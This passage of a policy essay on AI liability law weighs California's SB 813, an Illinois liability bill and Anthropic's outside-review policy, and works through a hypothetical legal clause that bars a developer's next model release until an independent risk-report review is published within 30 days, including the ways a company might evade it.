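Some legislators have taken up the idea, but California removed most of the reward from its bill, SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. It does not require developers to hire a verifier, and the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving verifiers. Developers may therefore have as little reason to take part as most firms have to join a GDPR code.

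By contrast, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April 2026 would limit lawsuits over disasters, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the limit would apply if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Ball would at least require a developer to pass an outside audit before receiving protection from lawsuits. Unlike both proposals, Anthropic's framework holds that complying with a federal safety law should not protect a company from claims under state law. If the law requires outside evaluation, the state does not need to offer companies protection from lawsuits to get them to accept it.

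### A worked example

Anthropic's policy, for example, guarantees outside review of a risk report in only two cases. The first is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, requests a review. The second is when the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has passed its threshold for automated AI research, and the company's leaders or the trust judge that redactions prevent readers from assessing the report's conclusions. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report, but the policy's section on outside review sets no penalty for a late review.

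The following clause is an illustration of a stricter version, with a law behind it.

| Part | Term |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Publish an outside review of each new model's risk report |
| Indicator | Days from the model's release, when its risk report is due, to publication of the review |
| Reviewer | A licensed evaluator whom a public agency picks at random |
| Deadline | 30 days |
| Threshold | No published review by the end of day 30 |
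| Automatic consequence | The developer may not release another model until the review is out |

Anthropic's framework for governments includes both random selection and the bar on new releases as options. The deadline is tight but possible to meet. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report dated 11 February and published its review on 12 March, 29 days later.

Suppose a developer releases a model with its risk report, and the review appears on day 29. The developer has kept its promise and may release its next model, even if the reviewer thinks the current one is dangerous. The review warns the public, but someone still has to act on the warning. Legislators could also bar the next release if the reviewer finds high risk. But the reviewer could then stop a product worth billions, so the developer would have far more reason to pressure the reviewer.

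Now suppose the developer takes three weeks to hand over its test results, and the review appears on day 50. If its next model is ready on day 40, the developer has to wait ten days. METR's second review of Anthropic's August report came out 83 days after the report, though METR was under no such deadline. A review that slow would hold back the same model for 43 days. The developer would therefore have good reason to hand over its evidence early.

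A slow reviewer could also hold up a developer that had done everything right. The agency could have the power to extend the deadline in such cases, but developers would then lobby it for extensions. A general grace period of 15 days would be worse, because a developer that releases a model every 40 days could release the next one before the bar began.

In the last version, the developer sees on day 20 that the review will be late and changes its promise to "seek outside review where appropriate". If the promise appears only in the developer's own framework, as under SB 53, the developer can probably avoid the bar by publishing the change and a justification. If the clause is in the law, rewriting the framework has no effect.

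The developer might instead claim that its next model is an "update" that the clause does not cover. xAI similarly argued that its limit on lying did not cover a coding model. Ball notes that companies already adjust their models almost weekly, so any legal definition of a new model will be open to dispute. A definition based on capability has another weakness. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that when stricter rules apply only after a model reaches a certain capability, companies may race to reach it sooner or hide their progress.

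Reviewing the whole company every three months would avoid arguments about what counts as a new model and would fit METR's finding about periodic assessments. But a developer that released a model every 40 days could release two more before the next review began.
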